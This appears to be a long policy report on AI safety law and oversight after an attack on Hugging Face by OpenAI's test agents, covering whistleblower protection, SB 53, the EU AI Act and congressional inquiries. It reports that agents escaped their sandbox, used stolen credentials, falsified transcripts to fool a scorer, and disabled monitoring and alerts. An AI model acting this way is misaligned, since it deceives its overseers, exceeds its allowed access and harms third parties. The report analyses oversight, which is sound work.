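OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep its employees from sharing information freely. Safety staff handle unreleased designs, unpatched software flaws and other people's data, and executives will probably show these staff less if they don't trust them. Outside reviews also depend on confidentiality, because companies would be less willing to let investigators in if employees answered questions the agreement excluded. OpenAI has not publicly accused Korbak of doing this, and he says talking to METR was his job.

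An employer may also have good reasons, such as the dismissed employee's privacy, to keep the details of a dismissal from the public, but those reasons do not explain withholding them from the employee. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI's remaining safety staff cannot tell which conversations with outsiders could get them fired. Some will avoid talking to outsiders altogether, even if OpenAI was right to fire all three.

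The three made a similar point in an open letter on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for abandoning outside auditors. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By the end of the month, 20 House Democrats had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

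### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a fairly narrow group of employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* describes a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester would normally qualify, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not.

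The employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not forbid these reports by contract or punish an employee for making them.

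The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the public, so SB 53 would probably not cover what employees told Time and the New York Times. If OpenAI fired Korbak for what he told METR, the law may not cover those conversations either, although his warnings to managers could qualify. A member of Congress might count as a "federal authority", but an employee would be wise to ask a lawyer before contacting one.

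Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning could then reach those officers and directors even if a manager wants to ignore it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and, if the suit succeeds, recover attorney's fees. The employee must show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

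Shifting the burden this way helps because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from those statements whether the company retaliated.

Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law involving AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

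In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

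### An evaluation cut short

Suppose an engineer is running a two-week test of whether a model can find serious flaws in widely used software. After four days the model has not reached the company's capability threshold, and an executive stops the test so the launch can go ahead. The engineer thinks the model was still improving. She has no evidence that it is dangerous and knows of no law the company has broken.

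SB 53 probably covers her because her job is to assess the risk, but it may not cover a colleague who maintains the test servers and saw the same order.

She should then read what the company has published. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the company's safety framework. If the company promised a two-week test in its framework, or presented four days of results in the system card as the completed test, she may have a violation to report after all. If it promised only "testing before release" and disclosed the test's actual length in the card, she probably has no violation to report.

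Without a violation, she needs reasonable grounds to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. She can honestly say only that nobody knows what the model would have done in the remaining ten days. The more carefully she describes this gap in the evidence, the harder it is to present it as a specific danger. The federal bill might not help her either, because its provision on a company's failure to respond also refers to a specific danger.

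The employee could use the internal channel, but anonymity would give her little protection if only four people knew about the order. She could also go to the attorney general, but if the company punished her, a court would have to decide whether her belief was reasonable. The employees who objected to the GPT-4 Omni schedule in 2024 faced a similar difficulty because the pledge to the White House was voluntary.

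Legislators could close part of this gap by protecting confidential reports that a company departed from its own test plan, whether or not the departure was dangerous or illegal. The engineer could then report something she can document. Companies also change test plans for good reasons, such as a broken test, so many of these reports would be trivial. A regulator would need enough technical staff to recognise the serious ones.

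## Incident reports required by law

Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to the state. EU law imposes a similar requirement, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Under these laws, officials should hear of a serious incident even if no employee speaks up and the company would rather keep quiet. But each law covers only the events it defines, and a California official concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was not covered.

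### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. A model can qualify before its release, so an internal prototype may count. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
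- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

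A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

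The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute requires only four items in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

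Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain. When these companies release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, which they can do in a system card. This publication requirement never applied to the prototype that led the July attack, because OpenAI did not release it.

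A company violates the law if it fails to report an incident or to follow its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

Some of these limits were late compromises. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. As a result, the theft of a full copy of a frontier model's weights would not by itself be a reportable incident. The part of SB 53 that protects employees has a slightly broader definition, which also counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss.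 The difference may be left over from an earlier draft, but it means that the same event can be a critical safety incident in one part of the law and not in another.

### The Hugging Face attack under each category

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was almost certainly right about three of the categories.

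| SB 53 category | Known facts of the attack | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, causing death or injury | No reported injury, and no public evidence that anyone took a frontier model's weights | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no reported injury | No |
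| Deception of the developer | Some agents falsified their transcripts | Arguable |

The attack was the kind of event covered by SB 53's catastrophic-risk category, but the loss was far too small. The law defines the risk by the size of the loss, so a lawyer could argue only on a strained reading that any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack is enough. It is hard to see how a billion-dollar risk can materialize without a loss close to a billion dollars. The law also excludes falls in the value of a company's shares.

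The deception category is harder, and press accounts have mostly described it wrongly or left it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". That overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the deception category. If the agents had injured someone during the test, OpenAI would have had to report it. The exclusion is also limited to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. It covers, for example, OpenAI's later test of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Fooling OpenAI was not part of the task in ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack.

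OpenAI could reply that a hacking test encourages deception, since hackers routinely disguise what they are doing. That is a fair defense of tricks aimed at the test's target programs, but a weaker one for tricks aimed at OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were not supposed to attack.

If the exclusion does not apply, the question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its "controls or monitoring". The best evidence is METR and Redwood Research's finding that some agents falsified transcripts to fool the automated scorer. The scorer belonged to OpenAI, and the agents expected it to check for cheating, which looks like a form of monitoring. OpenAI could answer that a scorer measures success and does not supervise anyone, and that its version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents subverted nothing. But the statute's wording also seems to cover attempted subversion.

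The agents' other conduct fits the category less well. They got past OpenAI's network controls largely by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to breaking in than to deception. Stolen credentials make an intruder look like an authorized user, but when the agents used them to get into Hugging Face, they deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

The hardest requirement to satisfy is the last one, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not define the baseline for that increase, and the investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique. There is a serious argument for reporting, since hundreds of agents were attacking a real company while some of them were learning to falsify the records that people would later use to reconstruct events. But that argument relies more on the attack than on the deception. OpenAI could probably defend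 a decision not to report, provided it based the decision on the weakness of the deception and not on the fact that the agents were taking a test.

The timing may explain why this question got so little attention. KQED's article appeared in July, and Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings about the transcripts. Mission Local asked the Office of Emergency Services about the attack after those findings were public, and a spokesperson replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the reply doesn't address whether falsified transcripts could make this incident reportable.

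A later disclosure may fit the deception category better. When California sued OpenAI in November, it cited the company's own report that agents in internal use had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for evaluations. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

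### When the deadline would have fallen

If the attack did meet the deception category, the 15 days would run from the day the developer "discovers" the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discover" among the terms that SB 53 leaves undefined.

The report was due 15 days after discovery, but the date depends on what counts as discovery. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so counting from then, the report would have been due on 4 August. Counting from the alert of 27 June, it would have been due on 12 July, while the attack was still under way, but there is no public evidence that the staff who handled that alert had seen falsified transcripts. If discovery means learning of the deception itself, the latest plausible deadline is 10 September, 15 days after METR and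 Redwood published.

The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because nothing public suggests an imminent danger to anyone's life or health. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, as KQED noted, but that does not establish that OpenAI filed anything under SB 53.

### The same facts under EU law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

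- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much broader than SB 53. One seriously ill person would be enough, and the harm can be indirect.

The Act's Code of Practice, rather than the Act itself, sets the number of days for reporting. The Code is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

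| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It must then file a final report within 60 days.

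The attack on Hugging Face fits the ordinary meaning of a serious cybersecurity breach. A report on that basis would have been due by 25 July, counting from 20 July. But the Act's own definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so it is less clear that a company must report one that leads to none of the four listed harms. The agents exposed private data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the data included personal information about Europeans, the fundamental-rights category might apply, with a deadline of 4 August. Even then, someone would have to show that the incident led to a breach of a legal obligation, and unauthorized access alone does not establish that.

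OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the prototype behind most of the attack was never released. But some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If that model was already available in the EU, OpenAI would have struggled to apply the exclusion to all of the agents.

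Missing a deadline in July would have carried little immediate risk for providers of general-purpose models, because the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July, so its application to the attack is hypothetical. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident, and the attack would probably raise the same doubts about deception. The main difference is the shorter deadline, which gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

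This table applies the three laws to the attack, taking 20 July as the day OpenAI learned of it.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Was a report due? | Recipient | Deadline, if due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Probably not, though arguable because of the deception | California Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, but without fines until 2 August | Arguable | AI Office | 25 July for a cybersecurity breach, 4 August for fundamental rights |
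| RAISE Act | No (from 1 January 2027) | Hypothetical, with the same doubts as in California | New York Department of Financial Services | 23 July |

OpenAI announced its role in the attack on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a filing would have given governments little advance notice of that role. A filing could have helped more with the agents' posts on the German wiki, which OpenAI acknowledged only after outsiders had reported them. But Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that episode either.

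Illinois's SB 315 was the first law in the country to require outside safety audits, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) notes. The annual audits start in 2028 and take place whether or not the developer decides that an event qualifies as an incident. If a similar attack happened in 2028, an auditor might ask how staff had classified the first alert, who had decided to continue the test, and whether anyone had considered filing a report. The answers could arrive many months later, so an audit is better suited to finding weak procedures than to providing a warning.

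California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. The laws govern who may carry out certain audits and how independent the auditor must be, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Independence is difficult when the developer chooses the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

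### What confidentiality gains and costs

Under SB 53, California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, or covered employees' reports, so a journalist who requests them can expect a refusal. The legislature said it exempted them because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

A company that expects its report to stay confidential may disclose more. It can describe an unpatched flaw without telling attackers about it, and it can offer an early guess at the cause without seeing it published.

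However, companies are unlikely to be completely frank in these reports. SB 53 gives no immunity for reporting. The attorney general, who is the official who would sue, can pass incident reports on, so he can evidently read them. The developer must also state in writing why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which could be awkward if a lawsuit follows. Compared with these risks, the penalty for a missed report is small.

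The exemption may also discourage companies from reporting borderline cases, because it covers "a report of a critical safety incident". If a company reports an event that turns out not to be such an incident, it may be unable to rely on the exemption, although others, such as those for trade secrets, might still protect parts of the report.

Legislators have no right to see the reports. Under the statute, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services "may" send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) wrote that the reports "will be shared" with members of the legislature and the governor, but the statute does not require this. A member of Congress would probably see a report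 only if California sent it to a federal agency and that agency shared it.

The summaries of risk from internal use are even harder to obtain. SB 53's provision on passing reports to other bodies covers incident reports and employee reports but does not mention the summaries, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to them to staff with "a specific need to know". The July attack began inside OpenAI, so a state legislator who wanted to know whether the company had foreseen the danger would find the summaries more useful than a report filed after the attack, but might need a legislative subpoena to get them.

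From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employee reports. Legislators could use the annual counts to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but they will not know which company to question. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may also have to leave out useful details to keep them anonymous.

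A count of zero would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to notice incidents, or that they decided the incidents did not qualify. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If officials keep to their reading of SB 53, the first annual report could include very few of those incidents, or none.

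### What companies have filed

There appears to be no public count of the reports filed under SB 53. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents. Developers can also use it to submit summaries of risk from internal use. The page does not list submissions.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. The law had by then been in effect for seven months. Her remark is evidence that legislators lacked information, not that companies had broken the law. The companies may have sent every summary on time, and Snow's statement does not rule out that OpenAI reported the attack voluntarily.

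The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand its logs.

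### Carnegie's advice on carrying out the law

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a detailed guide to implementing SB 53 whose lead writer was Scott Singer. The guide describes the law as a response to a dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in ineffective rules, but those that wait for better evidence may act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose how they manage risk, and government bodies then check their claims.

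The guide recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that can automate AI research. It leaves several practical decisions to the state, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should triage incident reports.

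Triage may be important because an office that receives a four-item report has to decide quickly whether to call the company, warn possible victims or pass the report to another agency. If the office treats every report as routine paperwork, the 15-day deadline achieves little. Under SB 53 as it stands, though, the office will probably receive few reports.

Better implementation can only partly solve that problem. The Office of Emergency Services can improve its form, encourage voluntary reports and explain how it interprets "discover" or "deceptive techniques". Such guidance would have been useful in July. But the office cannot make a company report a break-in that falls outside the statutory definition. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier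 developer". This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so legislators would have to revise it on their own initiative. Governor Newsom asked in September for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The guide also presents SB 53 somewhat more favorably than the statute's text justifies. It describes the "trust but verify" approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 relies heavily on trust and provides little verification apart from the attorney general's power to sue.

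Ziosi and colleagues, who wrote the Carnegie guide, know SB 53 well, partly because some of them helped develop the thinking behind it. The law's "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on both that report and the guide. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another of the guide's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, is now at OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues disclose these moves and state that the work was done before them. The writer at the Office of Emergency Services may well help put the guide's advice into practice. But a legislator who wants to know whether SB 53 was the right approach, and not just how to run it well, should also consult people who had no part in designing it.

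## Letters and hearings in the US Congress

Members of Congress have no right to see the incident reports that AI companies file in California, so after the attack on Hugging Face they had to question OpenAI themselves. Between July and October 2026, they asked the company for meetings, a briefing, written answers, documents and testimony. No law required OpenAI to answer their questions. It answered some, mostly by referring to material it had already published.

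### The first requests

The first approaches were private. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 28 July, in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet Senator Mark Warner that week. On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, they asked why OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. They also pointed out that the safeguards on AI models can hinder defenders who use the models to investigate a break-in. Hugging Face had run into this problem and used a Chinese model instead.

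A private briefing suits some of this material because a company can describe an unpatched flaw and staff can ask follow-up questions. But nobody outside the room can check the answers, and neither side appears to have published an account of the meeting or the briefing. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) make a similar objection to the off-the-record AI meetings that Chuck Schumer organised in 2023 as Senate majority leader.

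The public inquiry began on 10 August, when Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due on 24 August. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they cited two disclosures made six days earlier. One covered the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other covered an incident at the testing company Irregular in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access.

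Casar sent two other letters that day. In one, he and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic about its three break-ins, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). In the other, he and 18 colleagues asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, Common Dreams reported. Democrats were in the minority, so they needed a Republican to call such a hearing.

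### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. (The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the reply to 2 September, but Casar's response gives 31 August.) By Casar's account, OpenAI pointed to its Black Hat talk, its 26 August blog post, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. It also told the members that its engineers were building a way to shut down AI systems automatically, which it had already announced.

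The table compares some of the August questions with what OpenAI had answered or published by 2 September, when Casar listed the questions he considered unanswered. The row on warnings relies on a letter he sent in October.

| Question | What OpenAI had answered or published | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI learn of the attack, and did Hugging Face know first? | A full chronology, with the connection made on 20 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack | Little |
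| How often had models reached the internet without permission? | A footnote mentioning "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" | The number of cases and what happened in them |
| In which earlier tests had someone or something disconnected the monitoring? | Nothing, according to Casar | Whether the press reports were right |
| How had OpenAI classified the models under its safety framework? | No classification | The level, the date, who decided, and whether the required safeguards were in place |
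| What instructions and scoring incentives did the agents have? | Descriptions | The actual text |
| Had OpenAI told any government agency? | No agency named | Whether it told one, and when |
| Had anyone warned the company? | No mention of the two employees' warnings | Who gave warnings, and what executives did about them |
| Would OpenAI guarantee that this could not happen again? | No commitment | The same |

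In OpenAI's defence, its spokesman Nate Evans said in September that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This is a fairly strong answer to the questions about the attack itself, since referring someone to a report is reasonable if it contains the answer. By late August anyone could read when the agents broke out, roughly how many took part and what they were trying to do. Casar's own follow-up took the size of the attack and the dates of the missed alerts from the published reports. OpenAI could also argue that it gave better answers on 31 August than it could have given on the deadline, because its technical report came out two days after the deadline.

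The defence is weaker for the unanswered questions. Most concern how often similar events had occurred and what OpenAI had decided before the attack, and a report on one incident can be thorough without covering either. OpenAI could have given the models' classification and the date of the decision without helping an attacker. The question about government agencies looks even easier to answer, because a spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement. Yet by Casar's account, the company named no agency when members of Congress asked.

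Some of the members' demands were also unreasonable. They asked OpenAI to "guarantee" that such an incident would not recur, which no developer could honestly do. Casar treated OpenAI's silence as a failure to answer and made the same complaint to Anthropic in nearly identical words. He would have learned more by asking which safeguards had to work before OpenAI resumed its tests. The members also wanted OpenAI to publish the logs, when they could have asked to inspect them confidentially.

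The letter probably did not cause the disclosures that OpenAI later used to answer it. The company had agreed to the METR and Redwood review on 29 July, 12 days before the members wrote. The letter's questions may have influenced what OpenAI put in its own report, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Anthropic replied sooner, on 24 August, but did not satisfy Casar either. In his follow-up to Anthropic, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not supplied its internal rules for escalating incidents or said what it still did not know about each break-in. He also asked new questions prompted by OpenAI's report. When a company publishes a detailed account of its failures, legislators can ask its competitors better questions, but the next company may become less willing to publish such an account.

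### Two omissions that came out later

Two days after Casar's follow-up, outside researchers revealed the agents' posts on the German wiki. OpenAI's August reply, which Casar's office had already put online, evidently did not mention the posts, since the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed them. According to Senator Blumenthal's letter of 9 September, the researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts by June and had taken steps to cut off access.

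Question 13 in the August letter, about how often internal models had exceeded their limits, should have led OpenAI to disclose this. Question 18, about other incidents affecting companies, would have been less useful because its examples were breaches of internal systems and the copying of proprietary information, and OpenAI could have thought that posts on a public website were different. Casar had already listed question 13 as unanswered, so he could accuse OpenAI of withholding the information but not of giving a false answer.

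Question 6 asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company of the risk. Casar did not include this question in his September list of unanswered ones. Then the New York Times reported the two employees' emailed warnings to executives. Constantin reports that on 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats pointed out that the August reply had not mentioned the warnings. The people who wrote the reply may not have known about the emails. The members noticed the gap only after employees had spoken to reporters. Legislators can't easily tell that an answer is incomplete without another source to compare it with.

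The October letter had 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November. The members asked what the three dismissed safety researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI had considered it grounds for dismissal. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. Casar had set a deadline of 15 September for fuller answers to the August questions. He was still criticising the 31 August reply in late October, which suggests that OpenAI had not sent the fuller answers. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the October letter either.

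### September letters from the Senate

Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer seven questions. Besides the two about GPT-6 Astra, he asked for a list of every website the agents had used to coordinate and asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information they requested. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. This last question is probably the most valuable in the letter, because although OpenAI was briefing the committee by 21 July, it has not said publicly whether the committee heard about the June alert while the tests were still running.

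Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation on the same day. He sent 16 questions and gave OpenAI until 1 October to provide records of its policies and its handling of misbehaving agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* adds that he wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. Those would show more than another account of the attack because they date from before OpenAI knew the outcome.

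Hawley called it "reckless" for OpenAI to continue the tests after seeing the agents misbehave. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he relied on the METR and Redwood review, but notes that the review did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. OpenAI's technical report is better evidence for his charge because it describes the 27 June alert and the advice from staff not to stop the test.

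Hawley had more power than Casar or Blumenthal because he chaired a subcommittee and belonged to the majority. His subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which made it an unusual place for an AI inquiry. It gained a slight connection to the subject in late September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with a Census Bureau website. Only two Senate panels let their chairs sign subpoenas alone, and Hawley's is not one of them, so he would probably have needed the consent of Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who seemed to share many of his concerns.

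Hawley had made a similar request in 2025, when he demanded documents from technology companies about how their chatbots treated children and told them they could discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Such an agreement would also work for the logs from the Hugging Face attack. It would let staff read them without making working attack methods public, and would remove OpenAI's best reason for withholding them.

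Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead called on OpenAI on 10 September to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models. These agencies are better equipped than a senator's office to interpret the material, and they could look at it before anything went wrong. Congress would depend on the agencies for anything it learned from the arrangement.

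If OpenAI sent Blumenthal or Hawley a substantive reply, it does not appear to be public, and it is therefore unclear whether the company met either deadline. Evans's statement about the extensive investigation was its answer to reporters who asked about Hawley and Van Hollen. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) predicted that the company would probably not comply, and described Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to public anger. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

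As of early December, no congressional subpoena to OpenAI was publicly known. California's attorney general did subpoena the company, and spoke about the subpoena on 30 September, the day of Hawley's hearing. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### The hearing of 30 September

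Hawley called his hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported Hawley's statement that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Five people did:

- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group
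- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems.

Painter told senators that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious attempt to cheat on the test. He said the test involved about 10,000 agents, although the figure in METR's written review is tens of thousands. Otherwise he mostly repeated what METR had published a month earlier, which was useful to senators who had not read the long technical report. No current OpenAI employee was there to explain why the company had continued the test in June, and the questions in Hawley's letter went unanswered. Kim worried that many other incidents might never become public.

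Hobbhahn warned that models were becoming more capable faster than researchers were learning to monitor them. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said that in 2025 researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and could not be fully understood. A developer could train another model to translate such reasoning, but he considered that approach brittle. If he is right, future investigators may not be able to rely on reasoning traces as METR and Redwood did, even if they obtain the traces by subpoena.

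Gaudette described a different danger, in which an AI system guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The AI was helping a human attacker, so better containment at an AI laboratory would not have made much difference. The remedy was ordinary security at the utility, and Gaudette said many American utilities lack the staff and money for it.

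#### Who pays for the damage

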